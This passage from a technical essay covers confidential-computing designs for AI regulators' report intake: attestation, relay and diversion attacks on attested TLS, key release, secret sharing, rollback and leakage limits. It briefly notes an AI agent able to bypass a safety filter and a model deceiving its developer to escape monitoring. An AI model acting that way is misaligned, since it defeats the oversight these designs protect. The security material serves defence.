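A matching measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that it works well. Jin and colleagues' enclave proved each time that the safety filter had run, but the filter recognised only 54% of the unsafe conversations in a standard set. An intake program is more likely to fail when it opens a file, because software that parses complicated documents often has security holes. A malicious attachment from one developer, or from someone who has stolen that developer's login, could take control of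 the program and read the other companies' reports without changing the measurement from 52d9….

Testing finds some bugs, but a machine-checked proof can rule out a whole class of them. It shows by logic that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. The one for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. AI models can now write these proofs, and nobody has to trust the model because a sound proof checker rejects any faulty proof.

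People still have to judge whether the proof covers the right property. For example, a proof might show that the intake program's file parser cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which would block much of the booby-trap attack. It would not show that the program deletes reports on time or keeps one company's figures out of another's summary. Someone would have to state those rules precisely and prove that the program follows them. In a confidential virtual machine, the operating system would also need checking, and it is usually far larger than the intake program. This favours a small program with as little other software around it as possible.

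### False inputs

Attestation helps the regulator prove that the correct program faithfully processed the file it received, but not that the file was complete. If a developer leaves a failed safety test out of its report, the enclave will process the report without it.

Attestation can do more for the developer, who may worry that the regulator's staff will trim or edit the report before analysing it. Bicakci's design produces a single signed record containing a hash of the original submission, a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model reads, the measurement and the output. A developer with access to such a record could confirm that the enclave worked on the file as submitted. Bicakci adds that attestation cannot certify that the resulting decision was good.

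### Changes after launch

A fresh nonce proves that the attestation report is new, but the measurement inside may date from a launch months ago. If an intruder exploited a flaw to take over the running operating system last week, a report signed today would still show the same measurement. Restarting the enclave often from a clean, newly measured copy limits how long such an intruder can stay.

A second gap comes from settings and files that load after the measurement. A program might read a configuration file that sets whether it keeps logs and where it sends them. If the measurement doesn't cover that file, the host can change the program's behaviour without changing its code. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such omissions when it audited WhatsApp's enclave-based AI system, and they may be the most likely way for attestation to fail, since exploiting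 them doesn't require breaking a hash function.

The enclave designed by Jin and colleagues has a version of this problem because it deliberately loads the AI agent after measuring the filter, so that the agent can stay secret. A weakness in the filter could let the agent run commands and bypass the filter. They suggest accepting only text prompts at that stage, not executable code. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, includes its configuration file in the measurement and has the first program that runs enforce the configuration. A regulator could do the same, and could also leave remote login and software installers out of the enclave so that administrators have no ordinary way to change it after launch.

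### Where the machine stands

An attestation report can identify the chip, but it doesn't show whether the chip is in a guarded government data centre or on a criminal's premises, where it would be exposed to physical attacks.

*RFC 9334* offers a partial remedy, which is for the verifier to accept only chips on a list, where it would normally accept any genuine chip from a manufacturer. The regulator could have an inspector record the identity of each server installed in an approved building, and developers would then reject every other machine. Someone could still move a listed server afterwards or tamper with it on site, so the list's reliability depends on locks and inspections.

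### Trust in the chip's maker

All of these checks rely on the manufacturer's root key. Gloria Z calls the origin of the keys the hardest part of the technology to accept. Whoever holds a chip's signing key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid attestation reports for any program without having the chip. The forger would simply fill in the correct measurement, firmware version and nonce.

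The damage from a stolen key depends on which key it is. A thief who has one chip's key can impersonate that chip until the manufacturer revokes its certificate, and researchers have already extracted such keys. With a key that certifies other keys, a thief could make any number of fake chips appear genuine, and the manufacturer would have to replace part of the certificate chain for its customers.

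A government could also order a manufacturer to certify a key, and Intel, AMD and Amazon are all American companies. This adds little risk for an American developer reporting to California, since a US agency with that much legal power could demand the report from the developer directly. The risk is more serious for a European developer that reports to the AI Office in Brussels and does not want the US government to read its test results. The list of approved chips helps here too if the verifier stores the chips' own public keys, because a key that the manufacturer certified later under pressure would not be on the list. But the list does not help if the manufacturer kept copies of the secrets it put into the chips at the factory.

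A physically unclonable function would avoid the factory copies by deriving the key from tiny random differences between chips. But the manufacturer would still have to certify the matching public key, so it could certify a false one.

Even if the keys are trustworthy, outsiders cannot easily confirm that the chip does what its maker claims. Anyone can recompile open-source software, but a buyer can't rebuild a processor or look inside it without destroying it, and the designs of the main server chips are secret. An auditor with access to the factory would help, though everyone else would then have to trust the auditor. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish open designs for the small security component at the root of the chain, and Gloria Z notes that some open designs have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. An open design lets experts look for mistakes and back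 doors, but it remains difficult to check that the factory built that design.

### Signature algorithms and the move to post-quantum cryptography

If the signature algorithm were weak, a forger could fake an attestation report without stealing any keys. Intel's SGX and TDX sign their reports with 256-bit ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature algorithm. AMD SEV-SNP and AWS Nitro Enclaves use a 384-bit version, and AMD certifies its chips' keys with a second algorithm, RSA, so breaking either algorithm would be enough to forge an AMD report. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a large quantum computer could break both. The US standards institute NIST has issued post-quantum replacements, of which the signature algorithm ML-DSA is the most likely successor for attestation.

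The change became more urgent in December 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and report that NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and are unaffected.

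The statement does not mention attestation or name ECDSA, RSA or any other algorithm. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, but declined to identify them. Johnson (2026) adds in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government has revealed whether the flaws merely weaken the mathematical assumptions or break the algorithms completely. The recommended remedy is to adopt NIST's new standards, which replace public-key algorithms. That suggests the flaws affect the same broad family of algorithms as ECDSA and RSA, but it doesn't show that attestation signatures can be forged today.

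If ECDSA turned out to be breakable, attackers could forge signatures as if they had stolen every manufacturer's keys. An impostor could pose as the regulator's enclave and collect developers' new reports. Forged signatures would not let anyone read files that developers had already sent, but a weakness in the encryption used to send them might. Old attestation reports would lose value as evidence, because nobody could tell a genuine one from a later forgery without a trusted record of its date. The measurements themselves would probably remain reliable, because the post-quantum standards still rely on hash functions.

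Replacing the signature algorithm is harder in a chip than in a web server. The NSA warned in December that the cryptography in hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that some equipment will need replacing (Hale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Signature size is one obstacle. AMD's attestation report reserves 512 bytes for a signature, but even the smallest version of ML-DSA produces 2,420-byte signatures, so the report format and every program that reads it would have to change.

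Ivezic (2026), in *Altera Ships ML-DSA Secure Boot on Agilex 3 and 5 FPGAs*, reports that these programmable chips are the first general-purpose FPGAs with post-quantum cryptography at the root of trust. They use it for secure boot, in which a chip checks its supplier's signature on the software it starts. Attestation also requires the chip to create signatures and keep the private key safe while doing so. Widely used server enclaves still sign with ECDSA. Eight companies, including the cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, endorsed a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but Intel, AMD and Arm did not sign it.

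In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA. This attack is unrelated to the secret findings. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calculates that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the smallest version of ML-DSA, vastly more than earlier attacks. CIRG expects the attack to improve and doesn't yet know whether that will matter in practice. It advises continuing the transition, choosing the highest security level that an application can support, and combining algorithms that rest on different mathematics. An attestation report signed with both ECDSA and ML-DSA would follow the last suggestion, because a forger would have to break both.

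*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's list of approved post-quantum algorithms has a deadline of 1 January for national security systems. An AI regulator that buys servers for confidential reports in 2027 may use them for five years or more, so it should ask the chipmaker in writing when attestation will support post-quantum signatures and whether the servers on offer can receive the upgrade.

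## How a report travels to the enclave and is stored

A developer has to send Cal OES its quarterly summary of the risks from using a model inside the company. Suppose the agency received these summaries in an enclave, though its real portal may not use one. The summary would have to cross the internet, reach the right program, and stay readable for years on disks that the host controls.

### The path of one summary

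This design uses three enclaves. The intake enclave receives files, the analysis enclave reads them, and a small key service controls who may unlock the stored data.

1. The developer signs the summary with the company's signing key and connects to the intake enclave.
2. The developer's software checks that the server belongs to Cal OES, that it runs the published program, and that both facts apply to the connection now open. Only then does it upload the summary.
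3. The intake enclave verifies the company's signature, makes a random file key and encrypts the summary with it.
4. It encrypts the file key with the archive's public key, writes both ciphertexts to the host's disk and erases the readable copies.
5. It sends the developer a signed receipt.
6. Weeks later, the analysis enclave needs the summary and asks the key service for the file key.

| Key | Who makes it | Who holds it | Check before use |
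|---|---|---|---|
| Company's signing key | The developer | The developer | The intake enclave checks the company's certificate |
| Chip's attestation key | The chip or its manufacturer | The chip | The verifier follows the certificates to the manufacturer's root key |
| Connection identity key | The intake enclave | The intake enclave | The developer checks Cal OES's certificate and the attestation report |
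| Session keys | The developer's computer and the intake enclave, jointly | Both, until the connection closes | The developer checks that the attestation report belongs to this connection |
| File key (one per summary) | The intake enclave | Nobody in readable form; an encrypted copy sits beside the summary | The key service checks the enclave that asks for it |
| Archive private key | The key service, on its first start | The key service, in memory; three custodians have a share each | Two custodians check the key service |

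The intake enclave has only the archive's public key, which can encrypt but not decrypt. An intruder who took over the enclave with a malicious attachment could read new summaries as they arrived, but not those already stored. Anyone who copies the disks can spend years trying to break the public-key encryption, so the archive should use a post-quantum algorithm from the start.

### Tying the attestation report to the connection

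TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, opens each connection with a handshake. The developer's computer picks a secret number x and sends gˣ, and the server picks y and sends gʸ. Both can now calculate gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper who saw only gˣ and gʸ should not be able to. The server also sends its certificate and signs the handshake so far with the matching private key. Both ends then derive session keys from gˣʸ and the messages they exchanged.

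The certificate shows that the server belongs to Cal OES, but not which program it runs. An attestation report identifies the program but has no built-in link to any connection, so an impostor could fetch a genuine attestation report from the real enclave and pass it on to the developer. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that valid identity and valid evidence are not enough if they belong to different machines.

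Attested TLS is a family of protocols meant to link the two. They use a field in the attestation report that the enclave fills with data of its choice and the chip signs without interpreting. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) built attestation into the handshake so that programmers would not have to handle the details themselves. Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, took a similar route. As Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe it, the client sends a 64-byte nonce, and the enclave makes a new key pair for that connection and fills the field with

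H(public key ‖ nonce)

The attestation report travels inside the certificate. The client recalculates the hash and accepts the connection if it matches.

### Diversion and relay attacks

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led two studies of such protocols in 2026. The studies found different attacks, but news coverage has sometimes confused them.

A diversion attack sends the developer's connection to the wrong machine. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, examined Intel's attested TLS protocol and a draft internet standard. Both sent the attestation report in place of the usual certificate, so the client no longer checked whose server it had reached. An attacker who controls the network and has the attestation key of one compromised machine, anywhere in the world, can redirect the developer's connection to that machine. The measurement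 there looks right, and the attacker receives the summary.

Checking the ordinary certificate as well as the attestation report makes this attack much harder, because the attacker also needs the private key behind Cal OES's certificate. The list of approved chips described earlier helps too, since a key stolen from any other chip is useless. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a related check that proves which organisation a machine belongs to.

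In a relay attack, the attacker uses the genuine enclave to vouch for a connection that ends somewhere else. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested protocols that attest during the handshake. For any attestation report e, they wanted this to hold:

client accepts e on a connection with key k₁, and enclave issued e on a connection with key k₂ ⇒ k₁ = k₂

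They defined three levels of the property, depending on which key k stands for. Level 1 uses the shared secret gˣʸ, level 2 uses the key that protects the client's handshake messages, and level 3 uses the key that encrypts the client's data, including the summary. Level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1. They tested the property with ProVerif, a tool that treats the cryptography as unbreakable and looks for a sequence of messages that still lets an attacker violate the property.

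They examined seven choices for the field that the chip signs:

| Method | Contents of the field | Known users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The random number in the client's opening TLS message | Meta's AI system (earlier specification) |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce from the client | |
| 3 | The "early exporter", a value calculated from the opening message | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | |
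| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Cocos AI; Edgeless Systems' Contrast; a sample from the Confidential Computing Consortium; Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | A draft internet standard |

None of the seven prevented relaying, and according to Miladinovic and colleagues, none reached even level 1. With method 1, the attacker forwards the client's random number to the genuine enclave and returns the attestation report it receives. The early exporter adds little protection, because an attacker can forward the whole opening message. Adding the server's public key makes the attack harder, because the attacker must then also steal the matching private key to sign the handshake.

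This condition makes the finding less alarming for Cocos AI, the product to which CVE-2026-33697 belongs. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) mentions the CVE number alongside Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. But *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US vulnerability database NVD, covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. According to the entry, the attacker must first extract the private key through physical access, a side channel or a transient-execution attack (one that exploits work a processor does in advance and then discards). Miladinovic and colleagues accept the flaw but argue that their protocol is secure as long as the key stays in the enclave.

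Other products have the same weakness, but the CVE number doesn't cover them. Contrast's maker published its own advisory on relay attacks in July. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a September draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), still describes Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. According to Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Trail of Bits missed the relay attacks in its security review of Meta's system.

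The September draft calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because the flaw's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 is higher than those of several hardware attacks. The comparison is doubtful for method 6, where an attacker might need one of those hardware attacks to get the key. But keys can leak in other ways. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return numbers that weren't random enough while reporting success, and a program that relied on them might have made a guessable key.

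### The proposed repairs

One repair reaches level 2 by keeping attestation in the handshake and adding a cryptographic link to the message that carries the server's signature. Oina and Miladinovic report in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that Cocos AI has adopted a level 2 design. Level 3 may not be achievable during the handshake, because the final data keys depend on messages the server has not yet sent when it supplies the attestation report.

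The other repair waits until the handshake is over. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, have the enclave fill the field with

H(public key ‖ exporter value)

Both ends calculate the exporter value from the secrets of the finished handshake. If an attacker sits between the developer and the enclave, there are two connections with different secrets, so the developer's exporter value might be e71b… and the enclave's 30a9…. The genuine attestation report contains a hash made with 30a9…, but the developer expects one made with e71b…, so the connection fails. An attacker with a stolen identity key still can't make the two values equal.

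The developer's software must not send the summary until this check succeeds. The draft also forbids shortcuts that let a client resume an old session, since data could then flow before the new check finished. It requires the enclave to generate its own identity key, because otherwise someone outside the enclave might have a copy.

Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, knew of no attacks on attestation after the handshake, but a formal proof was still under way. Sardar is also an author of this repair, so an independent proof would be reassuring. Attestation after the handshake is still the better choice for a regulator building a new portal, because the extra delay hardly matters for a quarterly upload. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* describes TLSLatch, which adds a check on the current connection without changes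 to the application and might suit an existing portal.

A sound protocol can still fail if the code that checks attestation reports is faulty. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed that on AMD machines its client could accept an attestation report in which the crucial field was empty or missing. Developers should test their software with deliberately bad attestation reports before they trust it with a real summary.

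### Key release

The key that protects an enclave's memory is lost when the enclave stops, so stored summaries need a key that lasts longer. A chip can derive one from its own secret and the program's measurement, but then the archive would be unreadable if the chip failed, and an updated version of the program could not decrypt the old files. Key release avoids both problems by keeping the long-lived key with a service that checks attestation before it unlocks anything.

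Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a commercial version for companies that license out their AI models. The owner gives the customer an encrypted copy of the model, and gives the key and a release policy to a key broker that runs in its own enclave. The broker releases the key only to an enclave that has proved which code it runs. A different program, or the same program with different start-up settings, does not receive the key and cannot decrypt the model.

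At first, the company's attestation reports covered a whole virtual machine, which staff launched before anyone knew which programs would run there. The reports couldn't distinguish between two programs on the same machine, so either program could have fetched the other's secrets. The company had to add a separate identity for each program. A regulator could avoid this problem by giving the analysis program its own virtual machine.

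In the Cal OES design, the analysis enclave sends the key service its attestation report and the encrypted file key for the summary it needs. The key service checks the measurement against a list of approved programs, decrypts the file key and returns it over an attested connection. The archive private key never leaves the key service, so a bug in the analysis program exposes only the summaries whose file keys the program has received.

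### Splitting the archive key among custodians

An official with a backup of the archive private key could read everything in the archive without using an enclave. Secret sharing prevents this by splitting the key among several custodians. With a threshold of two out of three, any two shares can rebuild the key, but one share alone reveals nothing about it.

The method, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 42. The key service picks a random slope, say 17, and draws the line

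f(x) = 42 + 17x

It gives out the points f(1) = 59, f(2) = 76 and f(3) = 93. The first and third custodians can compute the slope as (93 − 59) / 2 = 17 and the key as 59 − 17 = 42. A custodian who has only 59 learns nothing about the key, because every possible key has a line that passes through that point. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a prime, so that all keys remain equally likely.

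The three custodians might be Cal OES, an independent auditor and a trustee whom the developers appoint. Cal OES and the auditor could then start the key service even if the trustee refused, so developers could not lock the agency out of its own files. Three agency employees would be a poor choice, because one manager could order all of them to hand over their shares.

Nobody should combine the shares on an ordinary computer, where an administrator could copy the key. Each custodian separately checks the key service's attestation and sends a share over an attested connection. The key service then rebuilds the key in protected memory. If two custodians conspire, they can still rebuild it on any computer.

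### Who approves new software

Every update changes the measurement, so someone must add the new value to the key service's list. An administrator who can do this alone can read the entire archive:

1. The administrator writes a program that copies each summary to an ordinary disk.
2. The administrator adds the program's measurement to the approved list.
3. The administrator starts the program in a genuine enclave on an approved server.
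4. The program asks for the file keys. Its signatures, firmware version, nonce and measurement all pass, and the key service unlocks the summaries.

The hardware and the cryptography work correctly throughout. An intruder with the administrator's login could do the same. Splitting the archive key would not prevent this, because the key service already has the key in memory.

To prevent this, the key service accepts a new measurement only if both Cal OES and the developers' trustee have signed it, after each has built the program from its source code and compared the hash. This rule is part of the key service's own program, so an administrator who removed it would change the key service's measurement, and the custodians would then refuse to send their shares.

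However, the trustee could delay an urgent security patch or block an analysis that might embarrass the developers. The rules could let the auditor sign instead if the trustee has not given a reason for refusing within, say, three days. Any of the three parties should be able to suspend key release immediately, because a suspension reveals nothing. The suspension should lapse after a few days unless a second party confirms it. Otherwise, a developer under investigation could use it to stall.

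Both parties also need to know that their approval covers everything that runs. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues list an August 2026 advisory for Contrast, rated critical, which reported that the policies it generated did not detect every substituted program image. People could have approved such a policy in good faith while the host ran a different image.

Once the new version works, the key service should stop accepting the old measurement. Otherwise the administrator could restart the old version and exploit the vulnerability that the update fixed.

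If the old version may have leaked the archive private key, the key service makes a new pair. It decrypts each file key with the old private key and encrypts it again with the new public key. This is quick even for a large archive, because file keys are tiny and the summaries don't need to be encrypted again. But a thief who already has the old private key and a copy of the disks can still read the summaries on that copy, so the new pair protects only later ones.

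Replacing the archive key also helps with deletion, which the EU's AI Act requires once data has served its purpose. An old backup may still contain a deleted summary and its encrypted file key. After the regulator re-encrypts the remaining file keys under a new archive key, it can have the old archive key destroyed, which makes the backup unreadable. This works only if at least two of the three custodians erase their shares of the old key.

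### When a machine dies

If the key service's machine fails, staff start the same program on another approved server, and two custodians check it and send their shares. A replacement intake enclave needs only a new identity key and certificate. No summary is lost as long as copies of the encrypted files exist elsewhere.

Recovery deserves as much scrutiny as normal operation, because staff are in a hurry and the software may use a different set of checks. OSV's *Contrast's unauthenticated recovery allows Coordinator impersonation* (2025) describes a failure in which Contrast's coordinator, the enclave that manages the others, did not verify the secret seed it received when recovering after a restart. An attacker could start a coordinator with valid settings but their own seed, and then impersonate the real one if they could redirect users' traffic. A simple defence in the Cal OES design is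 to include the archive's public key in the key service's program, which then will not work unless the rebuilt private key matches it.

An attacker can also pass off their own machine as a legitimate new one. In Constellation, another Edgeless Systems product, a cloud insider with enough privileges could have added their own machine to a customer's protected cluster, according to GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023). The software tied the new machine's key to its security chip but not to the measurements recorded in the chip. The company patched the flaw.

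### Rollback of storage

Suppose the developer files its summary on Monday as entry 41 in the archive. On Thursday it files an amended version, entry 42, which reports that a safeguard failed. On Friday an administrator replaces the database with Wednesday's backup. Every file in the backup decrypts correctly and has a valid signature, because every file is genuine, but entry 42 is gone. An honest administrator who restores a backup after a crash would cause the same loss. (Replaying stale data in working memory takes different tools.)

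A counter can expose the rollback. The intake enclave numbers every entry and also records the latest number somewhere the host cannot change it. When an enclave next opens the database, it compares the last entry's number with that record. A restart would erase a counter kept in the enclave's own memory, and a counter in the machine's security chip would be lost with the machine.

The three custodians could keep the counter together. The intake enclave signs the number 42 and treats the summary as filed only when two custodians have stored the number. An enclave that opens the archive asks any two custodians for their latest number. With only three custodians, at least one of those two must have stored 42. If the database ends at 41, the enclave stops and raises an alarm. The signature prevents a custodian from inventing a higher number, but a dishonest custodian could still present an old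 number. Using four custodians, and requiring three to store or read the number, would guard against one dishonest custodian, because any two groups of three share at least two members.

The developer also holds a signed receipt containing the entry number and a hash of the summary, so it can later prove that it filed the amended version. This protects an honest developer from an agency that loses or hides its report. The receipt doesn't help if the developer has bribed the administrator to make the report disappear, because the developer will keep the receipt to itself.

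The auditor can detect the rollback with an append-only log that neither Cal OES nor the developer runs. After each filing, the intake enclave sends this log a hash of the archive's current state. The auditor compares the archive with the latest entry and doesn't need to read any summaries. The log also dates each filing more reliably than the enclave could, because an enclave normally gets the time from its host. A reliable date could matter in a dispute over a deadline.

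The timing of log entries, like the timing of uploads, can reveal that a report was filed, so the enclave should post one entry at the same hour every day, whether or not anything has arrived. If an entry is missing, the auditor then knows that the enclave has failed or that the host has cut it off.

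## What may leave the enclave

Analysts at Cal OES need to learn from the summaries in the archive, so some information must leave the enclave. Programmers write a release rule into the enclave's program that specifies what information leaves and who receives it. A program that sent every summary to a newspaper could run in a genuine enclave, match its published measurement and pass every attestation check.

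The same problem affects every method of computing on secret data. *McFIL* (Zinkus, Cao and Green, 2023) shows that permitted answers can reveal a secret completely "without ever falsifying proofs of security".

### Full documents, approved questions or totals

Under the simplest release rule, named officials can read full documents. The enclave checks each official's login, displays the pages and records who opened what. It can also restrict officials to documents from the companies they supervise, but it can't stop them from leaking what they read. Incident reports probably need this design because *SB 53*, the California bill that created the state's reporting duties, requires Cal OES to review them.

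Under a stricter rule, officials never open the report. They choose from a list of approved questions, such as whether a company's rating for cyberattack risk has risen since last quarter, and the program computes the answer. Developers would have to file their reports in a fixed format that the program can read. Officials also couldn't ask a new question right away, because adding one changes the program and requires the same approvals as any other update.

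Under the strictest rule, only totals across companies may leave the enclave. That suits a public report, but a regulator that sees only totals can't tell which company to contact when safeguards fail.

One agency could combine the designs. Cal OES, for example, might publish totals, let most analysts ask approved questions, and open full documents only to a few officials, who record a reason each time they open one.

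### How much an answer can reveal

An answer drawn from N possibilities reveals at most log₂(N) bits of information, and k such answers reveal at most k × log₂(N).

| What leaves the enclave | Possible answers (N) | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a company reported more than 10 incidents | 2 | 1 bit |
| A rating on a four-level scale | 4 | 2 bits |
| Yes or no to 20 fixed questions | 2 each | 20 bits |
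| A 200-character passage found by text search | 32²⁰⁰, with an alphabet of 32 symbols | 1,000 bits |
| 100 such passages | 32²⁰⁰ each | 100,000 bits |

The 100 passages could add up to about ten pages of the report, so free-text search is close to handing over the document.

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) measures leakage in bits, where a leak of ℓ bits multiplies someone's chance of guessing a secret correctly by at most 2^ℓ. In an example from *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2011), a password has four equally likely values, and a login program reveals only whether one particular guess is right. Without the program, an attacker has a 1 in 4 chance of guessing the password. With it, the attacker learns the password a quarter of the time and otherwise has a 1 in 3 chance of guessing it from the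 remaining values. The overall chance is ¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½, double the chance without the program.

The doubling is an average, though, and an attacker who guesses correctly knows the whole secret. Bits also measure the amount of information, not the harm it could do. One bit barely helps a criminal who wants the exact wording of a jailbreak. But one bit is enough to tell a rival whether a competitor's unreleased model can break into servers unaided, if the rival thought both answers equally likely.

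N has to include every difference the recipient can see. If the program refuses to answer only when the answer would be sensitive, a refusal reveals the answer. *BlindStep* (2026), a design for joint reasoning over private data, notes a similar leak in its own output, where a list with fewer entries than the maximum reveals that no more valid entries existed. An AI model that answers in free prose has an enormous N, even for a yes-or-no question. The program should therefore choose from a few fixed replies.

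Short lists of replies are also easier to verify. Yasuoka and Terauchi prove that checking a program against a leakage limit is computationally hard in general, even for simple programs without loops. The check is more manageable when the limit is fixed and small. To show that a program leaks at most one bit, it is enough to prove that among any three secrets, at least two produce the same answer to the same question. A four-bit limit requires comparing 17 secrets at once.

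### Answers that add up

Suppose an analyst is allowed to ask whether a company reported at least N incidents, for any N the analyst chooses. The true count is 12, and the analyst knows only that it is between 0 and 63.

| Question | Answer | Counts still possible |
|---|---|---|
| At least 32? | No | 0–31 |
| At least 16? | No | 0–15 |
| At least 8? | Yes | 8–15 |
| At least 12? | Yes | 12–15 |
| At least 14? | No | 12–13 |
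| At least 13? | No | 12 |

Each answer revealed one bit, and six answers revealed the count. Zinkus and colleagues use the same method to find a 32-bit number, which has over four billion possible values, in 32 questions. Their software finds such sequences of questions automatically from a description of the function a program computes. In their tests, it either recovered the secret or reduced the candidates by many orders of magnitude. A regulator could run the software on each proposed question before approving it.

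The remedy is to fix the threshold in the program. If the only permitted question is whether the company reported more than 10 incidents, asking it six times reveals no more than asking once. Boreale and Pampaloni prove a general version of this in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*. Someone who picks each question after seeing the earlier answers may need fewer questions, but can't learn more than someone who asks every question on the list in a fixed order. The regulator can therefore calculate the worst case in advance. A list of 20 yes-or-no questions reveals at most 20 bits about a report, however analysts choose among them.

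The count restarts with each quarterly report, but *BlindStep* warns that repeated outputs from related data can reveal more over time. It leaves the policy for handling this to application developers. For AI reports, the release rule could set a yearly limit for each company. All analysts must share that limit, since they can combine their results. The program must also store how much of the limit they have used, with the same rollback protection as the archive. Otherwise, an administrator could restore an earlier count and let analysts exceed the limit.

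### Totals from a handful of companies

Totals can expose a company's report without naming the company, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. Suppose three developers each report at most 50 incidents, and the regulator publishes a mean of 20. Anyone can multiply by three to get the total, 60.

- A developer that reported 12 knows that the other two reported 48 between them.
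- If it compares figures with a developer that reported 30, both know that the third reported exactly 18.

With ten developers, nine would have to pool their figures to expose the tenth's. However, a developer that has announced its count has in effect given it to all the others.

Publishing the total as a wide band makes it harder for developers to work out each other's figures. If the regulator publishes only "50 to 99 incidents", the developer that reported 12 learns that the others had between 38 and 87. The two that pool their figures learn only that the third had at least 8. But bands also give the public less information, and when next year's total moves into a new band, developers can again use their own figures to narrow down the others'.

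### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would look much the same whatever any one contributor had reported. A program M satisfies it with privacy parameter ε if, for any two sets of reports D and D′ that differ in one developer's figures, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 1, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one set of reports as under the other. The program achieves this by adding random noise. A standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails on both sides. The distribution's scale is the largest change that one contributor could make to the result, divided by ε.

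One developer's count can change the total by up to 50, so with ε = 1 the noise has a scale of 50, while the true total is 60. The published figure would be useless to the public because it would be wrong by more than 35 half the time and negative about 15% of the time.

| Choice | Noise scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers, ε = 1 | 50 | The noise swamps the total of 60 |
| Three developers, ε = 10 | 5 | The total is readable, but one result can be 22,000 times as likely as under the other set of reports |
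| Three developers, ε = 1, hiding only single incidents | 1 | The total is accurate, but the developer with 12 again knows that the others had about 48 |
| 3,000 developers, ε = 1 | 50 | The noise hardly affects a total of 60,000 |

The first choice does protect the companies. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) gives an upper limit on what any differentially private answer can leak about u contributors with v possible values each:

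u × log₂(v × e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε))

For three developers, 51 possible counts (0 to 50) and ε = 1, the limit is about 4.2 bits, while the three counts together contain 17 bits. This limit holds whatever else the reader knows, so two developers that pool their figures can't work out the third. But the guarantee weakens with each publication, and for ten yearly totals, each published with ε = 1, the combined guarantee is only ε = 10.

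NIST calls differential privacy relatively mature and cites its successful use by the US Census Bureau and large technology companies. Those organisations have data on so many people that modest noise barely affects their totals. A regulator with reports from three or even ten AI developers would do better to publish wide bands or no number.

### California's yearly report

California will face the small-numbers problem almost immediately. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send a yearly incident report to the Legislature and the Governor. Its contents must be "anonymized and aggregated", but *SB 53* doesn't define either word or set a minimum number of companies that an aggregate must cover.

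There may be very few incidents to aggregate. Under the law, a developer's loss of control over a model, or a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even without injury, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If only one incident qualifies in a year, the total is the figure from the company that reported it.

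Removing the company's name may not hide its identity either, because *SB 53* makes developers publish each new model's release date and intended uses. If the yearly report describes a deception that happened in spring, during internal use of a model that went on sale in June, readers could search developers' websites for a June release.

The Attorney General must produce a separate yearly report on warnings from employees who work on these risks. A company's team for that work may be small, so even a vague description could help a manager identify the whistleblower. The law requires the Attorney General to leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

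Both agencies must also omit whatever would endanger trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Cal OES can therefore legally publish a band and a general lesson, such as the type of safeguard that failed, without dates or details of the model. An enclave could calculate the band, but a person should compare the wording with what is already public.

### Access to case files in the EU

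A regulator that wants to fine a company has to show it the evidence. Articles 8 and 9 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 set out how this works for providers of general-purpose AI models.

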